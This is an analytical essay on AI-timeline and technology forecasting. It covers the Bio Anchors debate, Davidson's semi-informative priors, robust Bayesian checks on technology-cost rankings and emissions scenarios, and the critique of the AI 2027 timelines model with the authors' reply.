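*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) rejects the whole approach of forecasting AI from the amount of computation the brain uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the essay as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much a brain uses reveals almost nothing about how much an AI would need. He compared the approach to forecasting AI from the date when a computer could run on 20 watts, which is about the power a brain uses.

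Yudkowsky then objected to putting the median in the middle of the estimates of required computation, as if they were equally likely to be too high or too low. Researchers keep finding methods that need less computation and rarely forget them, so an estimate based on today's methods will probably be too high. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, by assuming that the computation needed would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that this rate implies a gain of about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021, so researchers with 2006 techniques and 50 times the computing power should have been able to match the AI of 2021. He thought this absurd, since the techniques that made deep networks trainable had only begun to appear in 2006.

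He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and suggested that Cotra's adjustable parameters had let her reach that same estimate.

The best reply to Yudkowsky's argument is one he attributes to his opponents. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain and predicted human-level AI by about 2010. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Moravec's estimate of the computing power required should have been too high, and AI should have come sooner. It came later, partly because Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky gives the objection some weight but maintains that Moravec's estimate was irrelevant to the date. That answer strengthens his attack on the method but weakens his prediction that such forecasts will put AI too late.

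### Bounding or pinpointing

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had already read the report differently in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that nobody would build transformative AI by the brute-force training in Cotra's calculation, but argued that by the time a company could afford such training, someone would probably have succeeded with it or with a cheaper method. He therefore treated the date when brute force becomes affordable as an upper bound on when transformative AI arrives, though a soft one, because brute force might not work at all.

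Karnofsky turned this into ranges of probability that he could take seriously.

| Transformative AI by | His estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

An argument from unfavourable assumptions can show that a date is plausible without casting doubt on earlier ones. If AI could arrive by 2060 even through the most wasteful method, that is a reason not to dismiss 2060, but it is no reason to doubt 2036. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky concedes that the biological anchors report gives people who already expect AI soon no positive argument for changing their minds. He favoured later dates mainly because he saw no strong arguments for early ones and placed the burden of proof on anyone predicting something so dramatic.

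The report's wording was less clear about its purpose. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra explains why she would expect her figures to be too late, but then gives considerations on the other side and recommends treating the figures as a "rough central estimate". In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky called the method the best available for making a best guess. Readers could therefore reasonably treat 2050 as a prediction.

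His answer to Platt's law was more convincing. He pointed out that past forecasts did not cluster closely around thirty years, and that if AI arrives in the next few decades, "a few decades" was a good answer for much of the time people were giving it.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35%, and put the probability by 2050 at 60%. She had decided that AI would only need to automate AI research, which would then quickly lead to everything else. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. She had assumed this amount would double every two and a half years, so the error equals eight years of falling chip prices.

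A larger error in Cotra's Bio Anchors report was its forecast of effective compute. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Computing power alone grew 3.6-fold a year, as much as she had expected from hardware, spending and algorithms together. Algorithms improved 3-fold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she had expected.

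The arrival-time formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. At constant rates, 10.7-fold growth produces a given total increase 1.85 times as fast as 3.6-fold growth. Cotra's spreadsheet gave 2053 before she rounded it, which is a wait of 33 years from 2020. The faster rate shortens that wait to 18 years, ending in 2038. When the forecaster John Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, the model's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

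Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative task. Progress was actually faster on the harder task, where more room for improvement remained. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error. Most of the rest came from using image recognition as a guide to progress on the harder task.

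She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and she let them change the inputs. But the model used single values for algorithmic progress and chip prices instead of distributions, as Marius Hobbhahn of the research organisation Apollo Research pointed out, so its spread of dates left out two of the largest uncertainties. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

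Alexander concludes that the method was sound and one bad parameter ruined the result. Removing the strangest anchors and keeping only the human brain anchor, with tasks of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, contends that this does not defend the method, because averaging can cancel random errors among sound estimates, but two absurd extremes that happen to balance are a reason to distrust the method that produced them.

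Cotra estimated how far AI algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, a reader supported the critics by pointing out that these comparisons would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later. They therefore contained very little information about the AI of 2020, and the anchor may have been about right by luck.

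Yudkowsky was right that the report's dates were too late, but only partly right about why. He expected a different kind of AI to overtake the brute-force approach, and suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would stop improving not far above its level. Instead, companies got much further with larger neural networks of broadly the same design, although training them to reason step by step also helped. Karnofsky's ranges for 2060 and 2100 still look defensible. His upper limit of 50% for 2036 looks much worse beside Kwa's median of 2032, even though Kwa is forecasting when AI research will be automated, not when economic growth will rise tenfold, which has yet to happen.

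Social pressure may have contributed to the error. A commenter in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suspects that the social environment at Open Philanthropy favoured late dates, but admits this is hard to disprove. In 2022, Cotra described pressures in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier views look unreasonable, but most of her friends already expected AI soon, and almost all the criticism she heard was that her dates were too late. She is also the METR researcher who wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

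## Varying the prior and checking which rankings survive

Karnofsky's range of 10% to 50% for the chance of transformative AI by 2036 allowed for people who started from different assumptions than he did. Robust Bayesian analysis allows for such differences systematically. The analyst replaces a single prior with a set of priors that reasonable people might hold, updates each of them on the same data, and reports the lowest and highest results. The wider the range between them, the more the forecast depends on a choice of prior that the data haven't settled.

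Keeping the priors separate lets two people with different priors see how much they still disagree after looking at the same evidence. A weighted average of the priors would be one more prior, and someone who rejects the weights has no reason to accept it.

### A forecast from elapsed time alone

A calculation in Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) illustrates the method. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began as a field. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by 2036.

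The simplest version counts only years. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose that in 1956 the forecaster gave the first year a chance of p = 1/N. This is like having already seen one success in N tries. Each year without AGI adds a failed try, so after n such years the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n), and the chance that it fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next m years cancels most of the terms and leaves (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of success within m years:

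m/(1/p − 1 + n + m).

In this model, a first-year probability of 1/N means a 50% chance of success within the first N − 1 years. The table compares the chance of AGI by 2036 as calculated at the end of 2020 (n = 64, m = 16) and at the end of 2026 (n = 70, m = 10).

| First-year probability p | Time to even odds, from 1956 | AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | AGI by 2036, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 7.8% |
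| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |

These figures aren't current forecasts of AGI, because the formula uses no evidence except elapsed time. With p at 1/300, it would give 2.6% whether AI had made no progress since 1956 or was one step away from matching people at everything. The growth in time horizons from about one hour to 27 hours in less than two years is far better evidence than elapsed time. Davidson lists the exclusion of other evidence among the framework's weaknesses and intended the result as a starting point for further updating. He adds that the framework isn't useful when a forecaster can measure progress towards the goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

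The approaching deadline causes most of the fall from the third column to the fourth. With p at 1/300, six more years of failure reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370, but they leave ten years before the deadline instead of sixteen.

Davidson chose his values of p by comparing AGI with other kinds of project. He listed 11 technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had set out to achieve, which took a median of 75 years. The list is biased towards feasible goals because it includes only successes. He drew values from it ranging from 1/3000 to 1/50. A comparison with notable mathematical conjectures gives about 1/170. He considers all his comparisons weak but favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and would pick roughly 1/300 if he had to choose one number.

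A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong explanation of the framework, objects that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Nobody can measure this probability, p, but people can debate it by arguing about whether it was reasonable in 1956 to expect AGI to take 50 years or 1,000.

Davidson also tested the assumption that AGI arrives in a single step. He tried models in which researchers must reach several independent goals, keeping the chance of success within the first century the same. With p at 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% for one goal to 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. These changes are much smaller than the eightfold difference between the rows of the table.

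The definition of a trial matters more. If each trial is a fixed percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, years of fast growth contain many trials. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he defined trials by calendar years, 8% by research effort and 15% by computing power. Combining all three, he got 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He calls both ends quite extreme because each combines several independent choices in the same direction.

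### When data overwhelm a prior

In this model, the prior has little effect once n, the number of years of failure, is much larger than 1/p. Seventy years of failure reduce an optimist's estimate of the chance of success in the next year from 1/50 to 1/120, but a pessimist's only from 1/1000 to 1/1070. The gap between them shrinks from 20-fold to about nine-fold, and it would take 900 years of failure to reduce it to a factor of two.

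The record of failure caps the formula's result at m/(n + m), however high p is. For the ten years to 2036, this cap is 12.5%. The cap depends on the definition of a trial. When Davidson wrote, it was 20% with calendar years as trials, while his figures based on computing power went as high as 28%.

The result has no matching lower limit, because a small enough p brings it arbitrarily close to zero. Failure so far therefore counts strongly against very confident forecasts but gives little support to very sceptical ones. As Davidson points out, decades of failure can't justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 near 1%. People who do so must have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

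Two forecasters with the same p can also react differently to the same evidence, because one holds the initial view more firmly. Davidson controls this with a second parameter, the number of "virtual successes", which the formula above sets to 1. Suppose both forecasters start at 1/100 and see 50 years of failure. With a value of 0.1, the chance for the next year falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers much too large a change. With a value of 10, it falls only to 1/105. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. Varying only the initial estimate, and not the confidence behind it, would therefore miss some of the disagreement.

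Data can also help to choose among priors, since a prior that made success likely should lose weight when success doesn't come. If a forecaster gave equal weight to the three values of p in the table, 70 years of failure would reduce the weight on 1/50 only to 19%, and raise the weights on 1/300 and 1/1000 to 38% and 43%. The average chance of AGI by 2036 would then be 2.9%, compared with 3.8% with equal weights.

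The ceiling m/(n + m) is the same formula as Lindy's law, which earlier gave a 21% chance that the AI trend changes within 22 months. Davidson distrusts such rules because they assume that nobody had any prior expectation of how long something would last. Under Lindy's law, a month-old building would have an even chance of coming down within the next month. A prior that gives buildings even odds of lasting about 50 years reduces that chance to 1 in 601. Someone who in 2019 gave the AI trend even odds of lasting ten years would now put the chance of a change within 22 months at about 10%, about half the figure from Lindy's law.

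### Rankings that hold and rankings that flip

Someone choosing between technologies may only need to know which one will be cheaper, not what each will cost. Such a ranking can hold even when the forecasts behind it vary widely. For two technologies and a given set of priors, the ordering is

- **robust** if the same technology is more likely to be ahead under every prior in the set;
- **a majority ordering** if one technology is more likely to be ahead under most of the priors, but not all;
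- **unstable** if it flips, so that each technology is more likely to be ahead under a substantial part of the set.

As with the variants in a multiverse analysis, the analyst can change the majority by adding more priors of one kind.

Suppose that technologies A and C both cost twice as much as B today. Over the past 20 years, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.15 a year for A, 0.30 for C and 0.03 for B, with yearly noise K of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. By the error formula for a random walk with drift, a ten-year forecast from twenty yearly changes has a variance of K² × (10 + 10²/20), or 15K². If the shocks to the two costs are independent, their variances add up, as Farmer and Lafond assume when they compare two technologies. The chance that A undercuts B is then

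Φ((10d − ln 2)/√(15 × (K_A² + K_B²))),

where d is the difference in yearly decline and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. For A, d is 0.12. Its cost is expected to fall by 1.2 relative to B's on the logarithmic scale, and it needs 0.69 to close the gap. The surplus of 0.51 is 0.83 standard deviations, which gives 80%.

A sceptic might think that the differences between technologies' recorded rates of improvement are partly luck. The table shows the effect of a prior that halves those differences.

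| | Difference from B in yearly decline | Chance of undercutting B in ten years | Chance with the difference halved | Share of the difference needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 80% | 44% | 58% |
| C | 0.27 | 99% | 80% | 26% |

Only C's overtaking of B is robust under these two priors. A's lead over B reverses, although its 80% chance may have looked fairly safe. C also stays ahead of A (94% before the halving, 78% after), but no prior of this kind could reverse that ordering, because A and C cost the same today and shrinking the difference in their rates never changes which improves faster.

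The last column may be more useful than the two probabilities because it lets readers apply their own scepticism without first agreeing on priors. Anyone who believes at least 58% of A's measured advantage is real should expect A to be cheaper than B in ten years.

Halving is not an arbitrary amount of scepticism, because standard Bayesian formulas relate it to a definite belief. If the sceptic's prior for the difference is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s², the share of the measured difference that survives is

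s²/(s² + V),

where V is the variance of the measurement, here (K_A² + K_B²)/20, or 0.00125. Exactly half survives when s² equals V, which means that the sceptic expects yearly declines typically to differ by only about 0.035. Longer records would weaken this prior, and with 80 years of data it would remove only a fifth of the difference.

We can check that belief against Farmer and Lafond's published rates for 53 technologies. Across all 53, the standard deviation of the yearly decline is about 0.15, and a prior that wide would remove only about 3% of A's advantage. But most of that spread comes from five very fast technologies: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Without them, the standard deviation is a little under 0.03, and the prior removes nearly half of A's advantage, enough to put B back ahead of A. C's record is noisier, so it keeps only about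 40% of its advantage, but it still has about a two in three chance of undercutting B.

The ranking of A and B therefore depends on whether A resembles electronics or the chemicals and household goods that make up most of the other 48. A's decline of 0.15 a year is faster than that of any of those 48, which is some reason to doubt that A belongs with them.

The amount of noise affects the probabilities but not the orderings. Allowing for autocorrelation, using the value of 0.63 that Farmer and Lafond found to match past errors, reduces A's chance from 80% to 73% and C's from 99% to 97%. With the differences halved, the chances become 45% and 73%. In Farmer and Lafond's example, solar modules compete with a technology that costs a third as much and doesn't improve. Solar becomes the more likely winner after about 11 years at every noise level they tried. A prior that halved the rate at which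 solar's cost declines would lengthen that time to 22 years.

Whether the ranking survives also depends on the forecast date. A is expected to catch up with B after 5.8 years at the measured rates and after 11.6 years at the halved rates. A ten-year forecast falls between those times, so its ranking flips when the rates are halved. At fifteen years, A is more likely to be ahead under both priors.

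### Emissions scenarios under four sets of assumptions

Climate researchers have a similar problem with scenarios for future emissions, which often come without probabilities, so readers may treat the highest scenario as either an extreme case or the expected one. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*, estimated how likely several of these scenarios are if governments adopt no new climate policies. They fitted a simple model of population, economic growth and energy technology to historical data and expert judgments, then ran it under four sets of assumptions.

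Three of the sets differ in how much fossil fuel remains: 3,000, 6,000 or 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon. They share a prior for the year in which zero-carbon technology reaches half of its eventual share. This prior peaks at 2100 and gives a 2.5% chance to dates before 2050. The fourth set keeps the middle figure for fuel but has a much more pessimistic prior, with only a 2.5% chance of reaching that halfway point before 2100. In the researchers' Sobol analysis, the year of the halfway point explained more of the variance in total emissions, on its own, than any other parameter.

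The highest scenario remains an unlikely extreme under all four sets, although the pessimistic prior makes very high emissions more likely. In that scenario, the world emits 34 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100. The model's 90% interval is 6 to 28 billion tonnes with the middle or high figure for fuel, and 6 to 23 billion with the low one. The chance that total emissions from 2018 to 2100 exceed those of the highest scenario is below 1%.

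The middle scenarios are less stable. One with 23 billion tonnes in 2100 falls well inside the interval if we use the middle or high figure for fuel, but at its upper limit if we use the low figure. Another becomes less likely if zero-carbon technology is delayed.

All four sets use the same model, which doesn't let coal regain a larger share of the energy supply, even though coal does so in the highest scenario. Srikrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals therefore make this scenario look more extreme than it is.

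Their set of priors also includes one that is more pessimistic about zero-carbon technology than the standard prior, but none that is more optimistic. It is therefore a demanding test of the claim that very high emissions are unlikely, but a weak test of the claim that low emissions are unlikely, which also held in all four cases. Energy models have underestimated the fall in solar costs for years, so an optimistic prior would have been a reasonable addition.

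### Rankings that depend on weights

Many rankings combine several measures into one score, and the weights on those measures are judgments much like a prior. The United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries, is one example. Suppose that country X scores 0.9 for inventing technology and 0.5 for using it, while country Y scores 0.6 and 0.7. If w is the weight on inventing, X leads when

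0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w),

which is true whenever w is above 0.4. With equal weights X ranks first, but someone who cares mainly about use would put Y first.

In a rank-acceptability analysis, the analyst draws many sets of weights at random, ranks the countries with each set, and reports how often each country takes each place. If every value of w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, X comes first in 60% of the draws. This is more informative than a single ranking, but the 60% depends on how the analyst draws the weights, so it is not the probability that X is really ahead.

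| Weights the analyst allows on inventing | Share of draws in which X is first |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 100% |

X's lead is a majority ordering in the first two rows and a robust one in the last, although both countries' scores stay the same. An analyst who reports 100% acceptability should therefore also state which weights were allowed.

Another approach, data envelopment analysis (DEA), gives each country the weights that suit it best and compares its score with the best that any country achieves on the same weights. In the example, X would be scored entirely on inventing and Y entirely on use, so both would get perfect scores and tie. To separate them, the analyst has to limit the weights, which brings back the judgment that the method was meant to avoid. *Creating Composite Indicators with DEA and Robustness Analysis*, which applies DEA to the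 Technology Achievement Index, finds that it removes some subjective choices but not all. The remaining choices affect both the scores and the rankings, so the index still needs an uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

### A ranking of 1,757 technologies

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) divides about five million US patents into 1,757 technologies and ranks them by the estimated rate at which their performance improves. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks.

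Most of these technologies have no long performance record, so the researchers inferred their improvement rates from patent citations. They measured each patent's centrality, which is how often it lies on a chain of citations connecting other patents, and averaged this over each technology. They then fitted a line relating centrality to the logarithm of the improvement rate for 30 technologies with known rates, and used it to estimate the rest. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee had developed the method in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (2020) and found that centrality accounts for 64% of the variance.

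The unexplained 36% of the variance is large enough to change much of the ranking. Singh and colleagues give each rate to a tenth of a percentage point and refer readers to the earlier work for prediction intervals. A rough substitute can be calculated if the ratio of unexplained to explained variance is the same as it was in the 30 technologies. The logarithms of the estimated rates have a standard deviation of about 0.94, so the typical error in a logarithm is 0.94 × √(36/64), or about 0.7, which corresponds to a factor of two in either direction. If the errors for different technologies are independent, the chance that two technologies are in the right order depends on the ratio of their estimated rates.

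| Higher-ranked technology | Lower-ranked technology | Chance that the order is right |
|---|---|---|
| Network management (228.8%) | Information exchange between systems (213.9%) | 53% |
| Network management (228.8%) | Graphical user interfaces (142.1%) | 68% |
| Solid-state memory (41.2%) | Batteries and fuel cells (13.3%) | 87% |
| Semiconductor devices (42.6%) | Pharmaceuticals (7.1%) | 96% |

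The first row compares the two fastest technologies, and the second compares the fastest with the twentieth. One estimated rate has to be about five times the other for 95% confidence in their order. The broad contrast between semiconductors and pharmaceuticals meets that threshold, but the exact order of the top 20 means very little.

Comparisons between fields are also more reliable if the errors are independent. All of the 20 fastest technologies involve software, a field in which researchers have rarely measured performance over long periods. If the line fitted to the 30 technologies overestimates rates for software in general, software could be wrongly ranked above everything else even if the order within it is right. The estimates would have to be about four times too high before the twentieth-fastest technology fell to the rate for computer chips, 36.5% a year. An error of that size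 is possible. Singh and colleagues note that their estimates for software exceed the measured rates for many algorithms.

The most robust result describes the whole distribution of technologies, more than 60% of which have an estimated improvement rate below 12.5% a year. Even if every true rate were twice the estimate, most technologies would still improve by less than 25% a year. MIT News describes the method as covering "nearly all definable technologies", which helps support a claim about most of them but doesn't help anyone choose between two with similar scores.

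### Choosing the set of priors

A limitation of robust Bayesian analysis is that the set of priors is itself a choice, and a wide enough set leaves no conclusion robust. If p can take any value between 0 and 1, Davidson's formula gives a probability of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 0% to 12.5%. If a sceptic can discard more than 74% of C's advantage over B, the conclusion that C overtakes is no longer robust either.

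People can test a prior by checking what it implies before including it in the analysis. Davidson rejects a first-year probability of 1/2 because it implies a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI within the field's first ten years, which nobody should have believed about such an ambitious project. He also considers a first-year probability of 1/10 combined with a 20% initial chance that AGI is impossible. The failure to build AGI by 2020 would have raised that 20% to 67%, which he finds implausible and takes as a reason to prefer a lower first-year probability.

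Some extreme priors also contain a mistake. A sceptic could argue that AGI is very unlikely soon because people have tried and failed to automate their work since 5000 BC. With p at 1/100, this cuts the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. The mistake is to count a year in ancient Mesopotamia as the same amount of effort as a year in a modern laboratory. When Davidson weights each year by economic growth, the figure rises to 4.0%.

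A more formal solution allows strange priors of any kind but limits their total weight. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% of the weight to Davidson's prior with p at 1/300 and lets an opponent choose any prior for the other 10%. The opponent gets the lowest answer by assuming that AGI is impossible, which reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 2.6% to 2.3%. The highest answer, 3.2%, comes from assuming a fixed chance of about 1.6% every year.

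The range is narrow because the forecaster also updates the opponent's prior on the same data. A prior that makes success likely in the next ten years also made it likely in the previous 70, so it loses weight. If the opponent controls half the weight instead of a tenth, the range widens to roughly 1% to 6%. Choosing the share also takes judgment, but people may find it easier to state how far they trust a prior than to list every alternative.

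Analysts still have to use judgment about priors that the data can't test. A 70-year record can't distinguish a p of 1/1000 from 1/10,000, although the second makes AGI by 2036 about nine times less likely. When such priors would change a decision, an analyst can report the value at which the conclusion reverses, as with the 58% for A and B. The two sides can then look for evidence about that value, such as whether A's costs fall for the same reasons as those of computer chips.

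## The critique of the AI 2027 timelines model and the authors' reply

Forecasters can vary only the assumptions they have noticed, and an outside critic may notice others. A well-documented example is the critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks.

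The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 when the work began and 2028 by publication, and suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but thinks detailed ones are valuable because they give people specific hypotheses to examine.

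### The April 2025 model

The model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, about 30 times as fast and as cheaply. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were the main forecasters. The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons in five steps:

1. Start from a horizon of 15 minutes, the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.
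2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central value was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
3. Choose a growth curve and a doubling time. The central doubling time was 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9.
4. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap.
5. Shorten the result to allow for AI's help with research.

The authors later put 45% weight on superexponential growth and 10% on growth slower than exponential, leaving 45% for exponential growth. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of work (20,000 hours) requires 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, or 37 months with the 10% reduction.

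The fifth step treats these waits as amounts of progress at the 2024 pace and then speeds up the pace. If p is the progress made so far and P is the total needed, the published code set the speed of algorithmic research to

V = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^(p/P).

V starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5, Lifland's central estimate, when the superhuman coder arrives. The code then averaged V with 1, on the assumption that AI would not speed up the growth of computing power. With this formula, 73 months of progress take 38 months of real time, and 37 months of progress take 19. The choice of curve therefore moves the date from mid-2028 to November 2026. The authors' own dates for the two curves, September 2028 and January 2027, are slightly later, presumably because of the fourth step.

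### A curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date

The authors described the 10% rule in words. In June 2025, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned it into an equation. The critic, a computational physicist who writes under that name, began with the total time for n doublings, where the first takes T months and each one takes a fraction a less than the last:

t = T × (1 − (1 − a)^n)/a.

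Solving for n and putting the result into H = H0 × 2^n gives

H = H0 × (1 − a×t/T)^(ln 2/ln(1 − a)).

The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when a is 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite as t approaches T/a and the expression in brackets falls to zero. With the same a and a T of 4.5 months, that happens after 45 months, around the start of 2029, and the equation gives a complex number for 2030.

The date T/a doesn't depend on the starting horizon or on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The table repeats the test with central values and no help from AI research.

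| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Wait, exponential | Wait, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays reaching a 10-year horizon by more than 13 years under exponential growth, but by only eight months under superexponential growth. The simulation's median moved so far because some of its runs used exponential growth.

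The authors' Monte Carlo simulation could not have exposed this property. It varied the required horizon, which can change the superexponential date only within the limit set by T/a, and it varied T, which moves that limit but doesn't remove it. It held a and H0 constant. Each run stopped when the AI reached the required horizon, before the curve became infinite, so every run produced an ordinary-looking date.

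An ordinary sensitivity analysis would also have been misleading. Halving the starting horizon delays a 10-year horizon by only 0.8 months on this curve, compared with 4.5 months on an exponential. An analyst who tried only plausible values could have mistaken this for robustness. The absurd value made it obvious that the curve barely depended on an input that should matter.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the nanosecond test changes the starting time horizon but wrongly leaves the doubling time unchanged. The authors think doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, so a much weaker AI would be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. By their reasoning, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would have a doubling time of about 16 years, and its horizon would become infinite after about 163 years instead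 of 45 months.

This is a good answer for an AI that is actually weaker, but it does not cover a correction to the measurements. Suppose a reanalysis found that METR's horizons were ten times too high for every AI. The observed doubling time would still be 4.5 months, so the forecaster would have no reason to lengthen it. An exponential forecast would move 15 months later, but the superexponential one would move only about two and a half. Disputes about how benchmark horizons relate to real work would therefore hardly affect the superexponential forecast's date.

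### The other charges and the replies

The authors fixed *a* at 10% in every superexponential run without explaining why. The table shows how much the results depend on that figure, again assuming a 10-year requirement and no help from AI.

| Reduction per doubling, a | Horizon becomes infinite after | Wait for a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 73 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 51 months |
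| 10% | 45 months | 37 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 28 months |
| 20% | 22.5 months | 22 months |

Lifland had already added uncertainty about the parameter *a* to an updated model, which appeared in June 2025 while titotal was finishing the critique. The authors were less concerned about the fixed starting horizon. They said they plausibly should have varied it, but expected that doing so would have little effect.

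The model performed poorly when titotal backcast it, meaning ran it backwards from the present to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The formula for V also gave values below 1 for past years, which would mean that early AI tools had slowed research down.

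The backcast had uncovered a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, V − 1, rather than V itself. The intended formula,

V = 1 + 0.1 × 75^(p/P),

can never fall below 1. It also gives AI much less influence during the forecast. Halfway to the superhuman coder, V is 1.87 with the intended formula and 3.06 with the published one. The median requirement was about 60 months of progress, which takes 31 months with the published formula and 39 with the intended one. That difference of eight months is close to the nine that the authors found when they fixed the bug in the full simulation.

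With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted the historical horizons much better, but the exponential curve fitted the earliest ones worse. The authors admit that the improvement was partly luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing. They also argue that backcasts should not constrain a forecast too tightly when the record is short and noisy. That argument is reasonable for the shape of the curve, but it does not justify skipping a test that would have revealed a coding error.

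The *AI 2027* website published a graph that did not come from the model. It showed a smooth curve through METR's data, with a caption saying that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The graph also gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons fitted the curve less well. Two of the authors later compared new AI results with versions of this curve and said the results were consistent with their prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to tell.

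Lifland agreed that the curve did not represent the model. The authors then also found that their code mistakenly made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, rather than each doubling of the horizon. They apologised, but AI Futures Project maintains that the graph understated their case. It showed higher horizons for 2025 than the model's central path, so new results would have looked more impressive beside the real forecast. That may be true, but readers who compared new results with the graph were still not testing the model.

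The write-up of the AI 2027 timelines model did not match its code. The second version of the model, which the forecasters preferred, began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks. The write-up fitted an S-curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AIs would reach 1.5, the level of the best humans, but the simulation never used that curve. It used dates the forecasters entered themselves. Lifland's 80% interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave early 2026 to early 2027.

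The authors replied that the fit had informed their estimates, and they clarified the text. The critic, titotal, withdrew an accusation that the write-up had omitted the parameter, which was in one of its tables.

The RE-Bench fit also shows how a sensitivity analysis can leave out the values that would change the result. The authors assumed that scores would level off at 2.0 and reported that other ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. All of these are above 1.5, the score that counts as matching the best humans on the benchmark. With a ceiling of 1.4, AIs would never reach that score. The authors defended guessing the ceiling but agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose, and dropped it from their next model.

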